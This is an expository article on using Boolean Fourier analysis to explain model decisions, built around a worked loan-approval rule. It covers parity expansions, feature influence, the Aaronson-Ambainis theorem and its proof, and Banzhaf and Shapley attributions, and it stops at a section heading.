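# What Boolean Fourier analysis can and cannot reveal about model decisions

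## Writing a model's decision as a sum of parities

Boolean Fourier analysis studies functions on strings of bits by rewriting each one as a weighted sum of parities, which are products of the function's inputs. The standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014), takes many of its examples from outside machine learning, such as circuits, which compute a function of their input wires, and voting rules, which compute one from the ballots in a two-candidate election. A model that decides from yes/no features also computes such a function. Almost any other model can be treated the same way if an investigator deletes pieces of its input and records the output. The weights show which features the output depends on and which matter only in combination.

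The running example is a rule that approves a loan if feature 1 (say, a steady income) holds and at least one of features 2 and 3 (say, a guarantor and a house to pledge) holds. Each feature x_i is -1 for yes and +1 for no, and the decision g is -1 for approve and +1 for refuse. With this convention, a product of features equals -1 exactly when an odd number of them are "yes", though O'Donnell concedes that the convention is unnatural from the standpoint of logic.

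### Two functions from one model

The first way to get a function on bits is to use the model itself, which assigns an output to each of the 2^n possible combinations of n yes/no features. This is the global function. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* treats a decision based on several yes/no test results this way, and the loan rule, with its eight possible applicants, is another example. The global function's domain includes combinations that no real applicant has. In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) identify one-hot encoding as a common source of this problem. It uses one bit for each category of a variable, so most bit strings don't describe any valid input.

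The second way starts from a single input and cuts it into parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Each of its six words can be kept or masked, which gives 2^6 = 64 versions of the sentence. The masking function takes a pattern of kept and masked words and returns the model's output on that version, here its raw score for "positive review". Masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative. The parts can also be sentences, retrieved documents or patches of an image. When the model writes text instead of giving a score, Kang and colleagues measure how probable its original answer is given only the masked input.

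The first function supports what explanation research calls global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour in general, and the second supports local explanations, which describe an individual prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) draws this distinction and shows how much depends on the way a feature is removed, which the word "masking" leaves unspecified. It places 26 existing explanation methods in one framework. Some replace the feature with a neutral value, others average over a distribution of values, and a few train a separate model for each subset of features.

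In the loan example, the choice of masking method changes which features appear to matter, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Take an applicant with a steady income and a guarantor but no house (yes, yes, no), whom the rule approves. If masking sets a feature to "no", the model approves exactly when features 1 and 2 are both kept. Feature 3 makes no difference because it was already "no". If masking sets a feature to "yes", the model approves under every mask, so the masking function is constant and no feature appears to matter. If masking replaces a feature with a coin toss and averages the results, the outputs can be fractions, such as 1/4 with everything masked and -1/2 with only feature 1 kept.

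A local function also does not determine the global rule. Under the "set to no" convention, this applicant's masking function would be the same if the lender instead used the rule "approve if features 1 and 2 both hold", even though the two rules disagree about an applicant with an income and a house but no guarantor. The global function describes the lender's policy for all eight kinds of applicant, but it does not identify which features led to the decision for any one of them. The mathematics below applies to both functions, though the meaning of its numbers depends on which one the investigator has expanded.

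### Parities, coefficients and Parseval's identity

The parity x_S of a set S of features is the product of the features in S. The parity of {1, 3} is x₁x₃, and the parity of the empty set is the constant 1. A parity of two features is an exclusive-or, which equals -1 when exactly one of them is "yes". Flipping any member of S always flips x_S, so parities over large sets are as sensitive to single-feature changes as a function on bits can be.

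There are 2^n sets of features and hence 2^n parities. The central theorem of the subject is that every function g from n bits to real numbers has exactly one expression of the form

g(x) = Σ_S ĝ(S) x_S,

where the sum runs over all sets S. The number ĝ(S) is the Fourier coefficient of g on S, and the full list of coefficients is the spectrum. That some such expression exists is easy to see. For each input a, the product of the factors (1 + a_i x_i)/2 equals 1 at x = a and 0 at every other input. Multiply each of these products by the value g takes at a, add them all up, and the result agrees with g everywhere. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct features.

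The formula for the coefficients comes from one further fact. Over all 2^n inputs, with equal weight on each, every parity except the constant one averages to zero, because it is +1 on half the inputs and -1 on the other half. The product of two different parities x_S and x_T is again a non-constant parity, since any feature they share appears squared and drops out, so that product averages to zero as well. Multiply the expansion of g by x_S, average over all inputs, and every term vanishes except one:

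ĝ(S) = average of g(x) · x_S.

A coefficient is therefore a correlation. When g takes only the values ±1, ĝ(S) equals the fraction of inputs on which g agrees with the parity minus the fraction on which it disagrees. The coefficient is 1 if g is that parity and 0 if the parity predicts g no better than chance.

Multiplying the expansion by itself and averaging gives Parseval's identity:

Σ_S ĝ(S)² = average of g(x)².

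For a function with values ±1, the right-hand side is 1, so the squared coefficients sum to 1 over all sets of features. The spectral weight of a family of sets is the sum of the squared coefficients over that family. For a masking function with real-valued outputs, the total weight is the mean squared output. In both cases, the weight on the nonempty sets is the variance of the output.

The degree of a function is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. It is a blunt measure, as an example from *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) shows. A rule that outputs "yes" only when all of its n features hold has the maximum degree, n, but is very nearly the constant "no". With ten features, less than half a percent of its spectral weight lies on nonempty sets. Unlike degree, spectral weight distinguishes this rule from one that really depends on ten features at once.

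### The loan rule in full

The loan rule's expansion follows from two smaller ones. O'Donnell gives the first: the function that equals -1 only when both of its inputs are -1, which is "and" in this coding, is 1/2 + 1/2 a + 1/2 b - 1/2 ab. The corresponding formula for "at least one of features 2 and 3" is -1/2 + 1/2 x₂ + 1/2 x₃ + 1/2 x₂x₃. Put x₁ in place of a and the second formula in place of b, and collect terms:

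g = 1/4 + 3/4 x₁ + 1/4 x₂ + 1/4 x₃ - 1/4 x₁x₂ - 1/4 x₁x₃ + 1/4 x₂x₃ - 1/4 x₁x₂x₃.

Direct averaging gives the same numbers. The table lists all eight applicants, with two of the products that need averaging.

| Income, guarantor, house | g | g · x₁ | g · x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| no, no, yes | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| no, yes, no | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| no, yes, yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
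| yes, no, no | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| yes, no, yes | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| yes, yes, no | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| yes, yes, yes | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| Average | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The column for g averages to 1/4, which is the constant term, because the rule refuses five applicants and approves three. The next column averages to 3/4 because the decision matches feature 1 for seven of the eight applicants, and 7/8 - 1/8 = 3/4.

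We can check this on two applicants. An applicant with an income and a guarantor but no house has x = (-1, -1, +1), and the eight terms, in order, give 1/4 - 3/4 - 1/4 + 1/4 - 1/4 + 1/4 - 1/4 - 1/4 = -1, an approval. An applicant with only an income has x = (-1, +1, +1), and the terms give 1/4 - 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = +1, a refusal.

The squared coefficients are 9/16 for feature 1 and 1/16 for each of the other seven sets, so they sum to 1, as Parseval's identity requires. The empty set has 1/16 of the weight, the three single features together have 11/16, the three pairs 3/16 and the triple 1/16. The degree is 3.

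These weights show how accurate a simpler description would be. Dropping the pairs and the triple leaves a points system, 1/4 + 3/4 x₁ + 1/4 x₂ + 1/4 x₃, whose mean squared error equals the weight of the dropped terms, 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4. It has the right sign for seven of the eight applicants. For the eighth, who has an income and nothing else, it equals zero and so gives no decision, whereas the rule rejects this applicant for failing its "at least one of" clause.

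The coefficient of x₂x₃ is a correlation with the exclusive-or of features 2 and 3. Calling it an "interaction" wrongly suggests a bonus for having both. The coefficients also depend on how true and false are coded as numbers. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) expands masking functions in the same way but writes "and" with outputs 0 and 1. This gives coefficients of 1/4, -1/4, -1/4 and 1/4, where O'Donnell has 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and -1/2 for the same function. The squares then sum to 1/4 instead of 1, because their sum equals the average of the squared output.

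### Estimating one coefficient

Listing all the inputs is feasible with three features but not with sixty. A coefficient is an average, though, so sampling can estimate it well. The investigator draws N inputs uniformly at random, multiplies the model's output on each by the parity x_S, and takes the mean.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample mean strays from the true one, says how large N must be. Jin and colleagues use it for outcomes that are 0 or 1. To be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 - δ, they need ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples. The products g(x) · x_S take the values -1 and +1, a range twice as wide, and the requirement grows with the square of the range. So the number of samples is

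N = 2 ln(2/δ)/ε².

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 4,240 samples. This number doesn't depend on how many features the input has or how many the parity covers, so a loan form with three thousand questions needs no more samples than one with three.

The guarantee bounds only the absolute error, so at ε = 0.05 a true coefficient of 0.02 cannot be distinguished from zero. Halving ε requires four times as many samples. If the masking function returns a raw score, the investigator must also know the score's range, because a score between -10 and +10 requires a hundred times as many samples as one between -1 and +1 for the same absolute error.

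The larger difficulty is the number of coefficients. Thirty features already give more than a billion (2^30), and a rule's weight may be on any of them. The main obstacle is the computation needed to check them one by one, which doubles with each added feature ("Rare rules and exponential costs" discusses computing a whole spectrum). The number of samples needed grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of coefficients, because one batch can be used to estimate them all. A guarantee for one coefficient takes about 4,240 samples, and a guarantee for all 2^30 at once takes about 20,900.

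If g takes only the values ±1, its squared coefficients sum to 1 by Parseval's identity, so at most 100 of them can be as large as 0.1 in size. The important coefficients are therefore few, but the investigator doesn't know which sets they belong to. O'Donnell proves that g can be learned with error below ε if all but ε/2 of its spectral weight lies on a known family of sets. The investigator estimates the coefficients in that family, adds up the corresponding parities weighted by these estimates, and predicts -1 or +1 according to the sign of the sum. Wherever the predicted sign is wrong, the sum differs from the true output by at least 1. The fraction of wrong predictions therefore cannot exceed the mean squared error, which stays below ε if the estimates are accurate enough. The running time is polynomial in the size of the family, the number of features and 1/ε, so learning the function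 reduces to finding the right family of sets.

### Queries and random examples

The difficulty of that search depends on the investigator's access to the model. O'Donnell distinguishes between random examples, where the investigator receives uniformly random inputs and the model's outputs on them, and queries, where the investigator chooses the inputs to run the model on. Queries are the stronger kind of access because an investigator who can choose inputs can choose them at random.

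Random examples are enough to estimate a single coefficient chosen in advance, but queries make it easier to measure a feature's influence, which is how often flipping that feature changes the decision. An investigator with queries can measure it directly by changing one answer in an application and running the model again. An investigator with only random examples must wait for two inputs that differ in a single feature. Among 4,240 random strings of thirty bits there are about nine million pairs, and the expected number that differ in exactly one bit is about one quarter.

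In practice, an auditor who can submit test applications to a lender's system has queries, while one who has only the lender's archive of past decisions has examples. These examples are usually worse than the theory assumes, because real applicants are not spread uniformly across all combinations of features. An investigator who studies a masking function always has queries, since the investigator decides what to mask, but each mask adds the running time of another model run.

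### Other Fourier transforms in machine learning

Most other uses of the word "Fourier" in work on neural networks refer to a different transform. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these uses. The ordinary Fourier transform of a photograph expresses brightness as a sum of waves across the picture, where a high frequency means fine detail. Convolutional networks, the classic design for image recognition, shape that spectrum with their filters. The filters act on the image, which is a single input. The Boolean transform, which Belis and colleagues call the Walsh transform, applies instead to the function that the model computes over all possible inputs. They note that working on the image is computationally much easier. In the Boolean transform, the counterpart of a high frequency is a parity over many features, which changes whenever any one of its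 bits does.

A second source of confusion is a well-known finding about modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to zero at some number p. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found sine waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights and activations of small transformers trained on this task. For each frequency, the network placed the numbers on a circle and added them by adding angles. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes the last step, in which the network scores a candidate answer c with a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b - c)/p) over a few frequencies k. The score peaks when c is the correct sum of a and b.

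Those frequencies describe how a network represents one quantity with p possible values. A Boolean coefficient describes how an output depends on a set of two-valued features, and an investigator can estimate it without examining the network's internals. Both transforms are cases of Fourier analysis on groups, where the structure of the inputs determines the waves, but a function that is simple in one need not be simple in the other. For example, if the numbers 0 to 7 are written in three bits, the single wave cos(2πa/8) becomes a weighted sum of four different parities.

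## Influence: how often one feature decides the outcome

A Fourier coefficient describes a set of features, but a person whom the lender has refused usually asks about one of them, such as how much a steady income matters. For a yes/no rule g, the influence of feature i is the probability that flipping that feature alone changes the output on a uniformly random input:

Inf_i(g) = Pr[g(x) ≠ g(x^i)],

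where x^i is the input x with feature i flipped. In the loan rule, an income makes the difference exactly when the applicant has a guarantor or a house. Three of the four combinations of features 2 and 3 meet that condition, so feature 1 has influence 3/4. A guarantor makes the difference only for applicants with an income and no house, which is one combination in four, so feature 2 has influence 1/4. By symmetry, so does feature 3.

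The spectrum gives the same numbers. Flipping x_i reverses the sign of every parity that contains feature i and leaves the other parities alone, so

(g(x) - g(x^i))/2 = Σ ĝ(S) x_S, summed over the sets S that contain i.

The left-hand side is 0 when the flip changes nothing and ±1 when it changes the decision. Its square therefore averages to the flip probability, and Parseval's identity turns the average square of the right-hand side into a sum of squared coefficients:

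Inf_i(g) = Σ ĝ(S)², over the same sets.

A feature's influence is the total spectral weight on the sets that contain it. For feature 1, those sets have weights 9/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/16, so its influence is 3/4. For feature 2, all four weights are 1/16, so its influence is 1/4.

When a masking function returns a score, a feature's influence can't be defined as a flip probability, but it can still be defined as the average of the squared half-difference. *Random Restrictions of Bounded Low Degree Polynomials Are Juntas* (Bhattacharya, 2025) uses this definition for every real-valued function, and the spectral formula holds unchanged.

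Total influence is the sum of the features' influences. Each set S contributes its weight once for every feature in it, so the total equals Σ |S| ĝ(S)². For the loan rule, this is 11/16 + 2 · 3/16 + 3 · 1/16 = 5/4. A function of degree d has total influence at most d times its variance, because every set with nonzero weight has at most d features.

### Estimating influence with paired queries

An investigator can estimate the influence of feature i by running the model on random inputs, running it again on each with feature i flipped, and taking the share of pairs in which the output changes. Each pair yields a 0 or 1, a range half as wide as that of the samples used to estimate a Fourier coefficient, so a quarter as many samples are enough. An error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 pairs, or 2,120 runs. That is half as many runs as a single coefficient takes, even though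 the influence is the sum of the squares of 2^(n-1) coefficients.

To compare all the features, the investigator can run the model on each random input and then again with each feature flipped in turn. With thirty features, that takes 31 runs per input. About 1,740 random inputs suffice for all thirty estimates at once, for a total of about 54,000 runs.

The error is again absolute, which matters most for features that seem to have no influence. If none of 1,060 pairs shows a change, the investigator can conclude with 99% confidence only that the feature's influence is below about 0.4%.

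### Influence in four simple rules

The table applies the definition to four rules on nine features.

| Rule | Influence of each feature | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if feature 1 holds | 1 for feature 1, 0 for the others | 1 |
| Approve if most features hold | 70/256, about 0.27 | 2.46 |
| Approve if an odd number of features hold | 1 | 9 |
| Approve if all nine features hold | 1/256, about 0.004 | 0.035 |

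In a majority vote, a feature decides the outcome only when the others split evenly. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that with n features, the probability of an even split is at most 1/√n, so each feature's influence falls slowly as more are added. With 101 features, each has an influence of about 0.08.

The odd-number rule is a parity, so flipping any one feature changes the decision. Every feature therefore has an influence of 1, the largest possible value, although no single feature gives any information about the decision. Even someone who knows eight of the nine features can predict the decision no better than a coin toss.

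The last rule is an "and" of k features, so a feature decides the outcome only when the other k - 1 all hold, which has probability 2^(1-k). With nine conditions, each has an influence of less than half a percent, even though nobody gets a loan without satisfying all nine. An auditor who discarded features with low influence would discard the entire rule. Each influence is low because almost every random applicant fails several conditions, so changing one doesn't change the decision.

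### Direction, individual cases and causes

Influence has no sign. For a given setting of the other features, a "yes" on feature i can turn a refusal into an approval, turn an approval into a refusal, or do nothing. The influence is the frequency of the first two cases added together. The coefficient ĝ({i}) is the frequency of the first minus the frequency of the second. In the loan rule a "yes" never hurts, so the single-feature coefficients 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 coincide with the influences. In the odd-number rule a "yes" helps half the time and hurts half the time, which gives a coefficient of 0 and an influence of 1. An auditor who wants to know whether a feature counts against people needs both numbers. (For voting rules in which an extra "yes" never hurts, influence is the same as the Banzhaf index of voting power, which "From Fourier coefficients to attribution scores" discusses along with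 the Shapley value.)

Influence is also an average over inputs, so it can be a poor guide to any one of them. An applicant with an income and a guarantor but no house would lose the loan by losing either of the first two, but gaining a house would make no difference. An applicant with none of the three can't get a loan by acquiring any single one. The sensitivity at an input is the number of features whose flip changes the decision. Over the eight applicants, the sensitivities are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and their average, 5/4, is the total influence. Each applicant's masking function also has its own influences. For the applicant with an income and a guarantor, masking by "set to no" gives the rule "features 1 and 2 both kept", with influences 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

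Finally, a flip changes one entry on the form and holds the others fixed, so its effect on the decision is a causal fact about the model's computation. An applicant can't infer from it what would happen if she found a steady job, because the job might also help her buy a house or find a guarantor. Nor does it show that income makes people repay. The uniform average is another limitation, because it gives kinds of applicant that don't exist the same weight as common ones (see "When features are not independent").

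### When some feature must stand out

An explanation that names a few features can work only if a few features stand out. The simplest guarantee is the Poincaré inequality: total influence is at least the variance. This follows from the spectral formula, because total influence includes the weight of every nonempty set at least once, and those weights sum to the variance. So with n features, at least one has influence of at least variance/n.

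Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, recall another proof for yes/no rules. For every pair of inputs x and y, the proof considers a walk from x to y that flips the features on which they differ, one at a time in a fixed order. If the decisions at x and y differ, some step must change the decision. Each single-feature step lies on the walks of exactly 2^n of the 4^n pairs, so a rule that often gives different decisions to two random inputs must have many steps that change the decision.

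For scores, variance/n is the best possible bound. The average of n features, (x₁ + ... + x_n)/n, has variance 1/n, and each feature has influence 1/n². Yes/no rules can't spread their influence so thinly. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that some feature of such a rule has influence at least

c · variance · (ln n)/n,

where c is a fixed positive constant.

The proof starts from the total influence I. If I is larger than a small multiple of variance · ln n, then the average influence is already large enough. Otherwise, since I weights each set by its size, at least half of the variance must lie on sets of at most 2I/variance features. For each feature i, define a function that is ±1 where i decides the outcome and 0 elsewhere. If i rarely decides, this function is zero on nearly all inputs, so by the hypercontractive inequality it has little weight on small sets. Specifically, the sum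 of 3^(-|S|) ĝ(S)² over the sets containing i is at most Inf_i(g)^(3/2). If every influence were tiny, the small sets would have too little total weight to make up half of the variance. So in this case some feature must have an influence far above (ln n)/n.

A rule known as "tribes" shows that the logarithm cannot be improved. Split the features into groups and approve if all the features in at least one group hold. With 1,024 groups of ten, the rule refuses about 37% of random inputs, so it is fairly balanced. Each of its 10,240 features has an influence of about 0.0007. That is eight times what the Poincaré inequality guarantees, but it would be hard to call any of these features important. A balanced decision, then, need not have a feature that matters much. (Friedgut's theorem, in "Low-degree concentration: when small groups of features carry the decision", gives a stronger conclusion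 when total influence is small.)

### Decision trees always have an influential feature

A better guarantee needs some assumption about how the rule works. Suppose that a decision tree computes it, by reading one feature at a time and choosing the next according to the answers so far. O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in 2005 that

variance ≤ Σ δ_i Inf_i(g),

where δ_i is the probability that the tree reads feature i on a random input. The δ_i add up to the average number of features read, so some feature has influence at least equal to the variance divided by that average. The total number of features doesn't appear.

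The proof compares two independent random inputs, x and y. We run the tree on x and copy the values it reads into y. The altered y follows the same path through the tree as x, so it gets the same decision. We then restore y's original values one at a time, in the order the tree read them. If x and y have different decisions, one of these restorations must change the decision. Each restoration replaces one feature of a uniformly random input with a fresh random value, which flips the feature half the time. The probability that restoring feature i changes the decision is therefore half its influence, and adding up over the features the tree reads gives the inequality.

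The loan rule attains equality. Its natural tree reads feature 1 and stops if the answer is "no". Otherwise it reads feature 2, and it reads feature 3 only if feature 2 is "no". The reading probabilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying each by the feature's influence and adding the results gives 3/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16, which is the rule's variance.

The bound can be much stronger when it uses the average number of features read instead of the maximum. Turturean's example is a rule that says "yes" if feature 1 holds or if all the other features hold. Any tree for this rule must read at least n - 1 features on some inputs, so the influence that a depth-based bound can guarantee is at most 1/(n - 1). But a tree that begins with feature 1 reads fewer than two features on average, and the inequality then guarantees an influence of about one half.

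A version of the inequality also covers models that no small tree computes exactly. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) uses this version, which bounds the covariance between any function and a decision tree. Suppose a model approves half of all inputs and agrees with a tree of depth five on 90% of them. Their covariance is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, so the model must have a feature with influence at least 0.8/5 = 0.16. Fitting a shallow tree to a model therefore gives a lower bound on the model's largest influence, provided that the inputs are uniform.

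### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

For yes/no rules, low degree is enough to guarantee an influential feature. Nisan and Szegedy showed that a yes/no rule of degree d has a decision tree whose depth is at most a fixed power of d, and the inequality for decision trees then guarantees that some feature is influential. Guaranteeing one is harder for scores, because a score of low degree can require a deep tree. For example, the average of n features has degree 1, but a tree must read all n of them to compute it exactly.

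Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that bounded scores of low degree still have influential features. The question came from their work in quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm consults its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its announcement of the proof, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to switches, using the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, with each switch at 0 or 1. Flipping switch 4 always moves the dial by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, the square of that change. Scores between 0 and 1 need no halving. Switch 3 has influence 0.01, and switches 1 and 2 have influence 0.02 each, because each moves the dial only when the other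 is on.

Turturean proved the conjecture in November 2026. Every function f of degree at most d with values between -1 and +1 has a feature with influence at least

c · Var(f)^(5/2)/d^6,

where c is about 0.00008. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound takes the simpler form (variance/d)^7. The best earlier bounds for general bounded functions shrank exponentially with the degree. A research system at Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the first complete proof on the third day of a run. That version had exponent 22 in place of 7, and the system then lowered it to 11 and finally to 7. The proof assistant Lean, in which a computer checks every step, accepted the final version, and Blanc and colleagues worked through the argument and wrote an exposition of it.

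The advance is in how the bound grows, but its values are tiny. For variance 1/4 and degree 10, it guarantees an influence of about 2.5 × 10^-12, compared with about 2.7 × 10^-23 from an earlier bound, variance²/(d⁴e^(4d)). The elementary bound variance/n, which follows from the Poincaré inequality, is stronger than both until the number of features passes roughly 100 billion. Someone auditing a loan model would therefore learn nothing from the theorem beyond what the Poincaré inequality already provides. The theorem matters because its guarantee, unlike variance/n, doesn't weaken as features are added.

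The best exponents are unknown. For the average of n features, each feature's influence equals the square of the variance, so the exponent of the variance cannot be lower than 2. The bound must also depend on the degree, because majority has variance 1 but its influences tend to zero as the number of features grows.

### How the proof works

The proof that Blanc and colleagues present starts with certificates. An ordinary certificate for a yes/no decision is a set of features whose values fix the decision regardless of the other features ("Sufficient reasons: explaining one decision with a guarantee" treats these sets as explanations). A fractional certificate for a score f at an input x instead gives each feature a nonnegative weight, such that for every other input y, the weights on the features where x and y differ add up to at least |f(x) - f(y)|. The proof uses low degree only through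 an earlier result by Agarwal and Ben-David, that a bounded function of degree d has a fractional certificate at every input whose weights sum to at most a constant times d².

Certificate sizes give a lower bound on the largest influence in any yes/no rule that isn't constant. The bound is four times the product of two averages over all inputs. In the first, each approved input contributes 1 divided by the size of its certificate, and each refused input contributes 0. The second reverses these roles. In the loan rule, the four applicants without an income have certificates of size 1, because having no income is enough for a refusal, and the other four have certificates of size 2. The averages are 3/16 for approvals and 9/16 for refusals, so the largest influence must be at least 27/64, or about 0.42, and its actual value is 3/4.

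This inequality can be applied to a score f by choosing a threshold t and considering the yes/no rule "f is above t". Dividing the certificate at x by |f(x) - t| gives a certificate for the new rule. Inputs with scores close to the threshold get very large certificates, but they barely lower an average of 1/size. An inequality based on the largest certificate would fail here, and the use of averages is new. Both averages are necessary. In the tribes rule, every approval has a small certificate, one complete group, yet no feature has much influence because refusals need large certificates. This example refutes an earlier conjecture of Lovett and Zhang, who had hoped to prove the theorem from the certificates on one side alone.

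The proof of the inequality compares approved inputs with refused ones. Two ordinary certificates for opposite decisions must share a feature on which the inputs differ, since otherwise some input would match both and receive both decisions. For ordinary certificates, one version of the argument reduces to the Poincaré inequality. Fractional certificates can overlap far less. In a majority vote, the all-yes and all-no inputs both have certificates with weight 2/n on every feature, so their overlap, the sum of the products of the weights, is only 4/n.

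Blanc and colleagues handle this with a "routing lemma". For each approved x and refused y, the lemma gives another approved input z near y. Across all pairs, the fraction in which z and y differ on feature i is at most Inf_i(g)/4. z also agrees with y on the features that have heavy weight in y's certificate, provided that x would still be approved after any combination of changes to those features. Since z and y receive opposite decisions, the features on which they differ must have a total weight of at least 1 in y's certificate. These features are all light, so there must be many of them, which requires large influences.

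The lemma can be proved by an elementary walk from input to input if the condition on heavy features is dropped. The only known proof that includes the condition uses determinants. A determinant adds up one term for each permutation of the approved inputs, with a plus or minus sign, and many terms cancel. The proof establishes that a suitable term survives and corresponds to a permutation with the required properties.

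Huffstutler and colleagues give a shorter proof that starts from a special case of the certificate inequality. They first build a decision tree that correlates with the score, then use the covariance inequality to find an influential feature. Their bound, a constant times variance^12/d^12, is weaker.

### Reading the most influential feature first

The theorem justifies a simple way to predict a score from a few features. Read the most influential feature, fix it at the value found, recompute the influences of the function that remains, and repeat. When the remaining variance is small enough, stop and output the average over the features not yet read. (Work on decision trees calls reading a feature a "query", which is different from running the model on a chosen input.)

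This procedure ends because fixing a feature lowers the expected total influence by exactly that feature's influence. In the loan rule, the total starts at 5/4, and the procedure first reads feature 1, whose influence is 3/4. If the answer is "no", the decision is settled and the total drops to 0. If it is "yes", the remaining rule is "at least one of features 2 and 3", in which each feature has influence 1/2, so the total is 1. The expected total is now (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, which is 5/4 - 3/4. The procedure goes on to reproduce the natural tree. In general, the total starts at no more than d times the variance, and the theorem guarantees that each reading removes a minimum amount while the variance stays high.

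For the polynomial of a quantum algorithm that queries its input T times, Turturean derives an upper limit of (4T)^8 ε^(-14) δ^(-8) readings, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the fraction of inputs on which the prediction may fail. Even with T = 1 and both tolerances at 0.1, that is about 7 × 10^26. The procedure may need far fewer readings on a real model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The limit also excludes the paired queries an investigator must make after each reading to estimate which feature is most influential.

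The guarantee covers most inputs, but the exceptions may be the ones that matter. For an "and" of twenty features, the variance is so small that the procedure stops before reading any of them and predicts a refusal. It errs on only about one input in a million, but that includes every applicant the rule approves. Quantum computing has the same gap between most inputs and the ones that matter. Aaronson stresses that Shor's factoring algorithm keeps its advantage because it works on periodic inputs, which are a vanishingly small share of all strings.

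The theorem also requires that the function have no weight at all above degree d. Having nearly all its weight at or below degree d is not always enough. Bhattacharya describes a bounded function, due to Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell, whose weight above degree k is only about exp(-k²), up to constants in the exponent. Even a rough approximation of this function requires reading a constant fraction of all the features.

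The assumption of a uniform distribution is easier to relax, though only partly. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, proved that the statement for uniform inputs is equivalent to two others. In one, the features are independent but each is "yes" with a fixed probability p other than 1/2. In the other, inputs are drawn uniformly from those with a fixed number of "yes" answers. Turturean's proof therefore settles these cases too. The second case allows some dependence between features, but only of a very symmetric kind. Flipping one feature there also changes the number of "yes" answers, so the influence depends on how the model treats inputs that never occur. Neither result provides a guarantee for a general population of applicants, whose incomes, guarantors and houses are correlated in irregular ways.

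## From Fourier coefficients to attribution scores

Influence summarises a rule over all inputs. Software that explains individual decisions more often reports attributions. These score each feature by how much it contributed to one output, and they can be negative. Two of the best-known attributions, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value, began as measures of power in voting and coalitions. Both are weighted sums of Fourier coefficients.

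The simplest case is an applicant who answers "yes" to everything, compared with a baseline of "no" to everything. Masking a feature sets it to "no", so this applicant's masking function covers the same inputs as the rule itself. Let v = (1 - g)/2 be the approval score, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Let v(S) be the score when the features in S are "yes" and the rest are "no". The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that lacks it is the change in score when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S). With x_i = +1, it equals the half-difference (g(x) - g(x^i))/2 used above for influence, so

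v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S) = Σ ĝ(T) x_{T∖i}, summed over the sets T that contain i,

where x_{T∖i} is the parity of the other features in T.

### Banzhaf and Shapley values

The Banzhaf value of feature i is its average marginal contribution over all sets S that lack it, with equal weight on each. Every parity except the constant one averages to zero, so only the set {i} survives:

Banzhaf value of i = ĝ({i}).

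For the loan rule this gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as the influences.

The Shapley value uses a different average. The features switch from "no" to "yes" one at a time in a random order, and each receives the change in score at its turn. To compute the average, give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature is already "yes" with probability t, independently of the rest. The average of x_j is then (1 - t) - t = 1 - 2t, and a parity of k - 1 such features averages (1 - 2t)^(k-1). Averaging over t as well gives 1/k when k is odd and 0 when k is even, because an odd power of 1 - 2t takes opposite values on the two halves of the interval. Therefore

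Shapley value of i = Σ ĝ(S)/|S|, summed over the odd-sized sets S that contain i.

Kang and colleagues derive the same formula by a longer route, through the Möbius coefficients described below.

In the loan rule, each feature belongs to two odd-sized sets, the set containing only that feature and the set of all three. The three-feature set has coefficient -1/4, which is split equally and adds -1/12 to each feature's score. Feature 1 therefore gets 3/4 - 1/12 = 2/3, and features 2 and 3 get 1/4 - 1/12 = 1/6 each. Listing the six orders in which the features can arrive confirms this. Feature 1 completes the approval in the four orders where it arrives second or third. In the other two orders, feature 1 arrives first and the second feature completes the approval, so features 2 and 3 each do so once.

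The Shapley values sum to 1, the difference in score between the applicant and the baseline. They always sum to that difference, a property called efficiency, because the changes add up to it in every order. The Banzhaf values sum to 5/4 here and have no fixed total.

In terms of arrival times, the Banzhaf value is the average marginal contribution at t = 1/2, and the Shapley value is the average over all t. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026), a paper on constraint satisfaction problems, makes the same link for influences. It defines a feature's Shapley value as its influence under a special non-uniform distribution of inputs, and connects this to the feature's influences when every feature is "yes" with a fixed probability p.

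### Even-sized sets drop out

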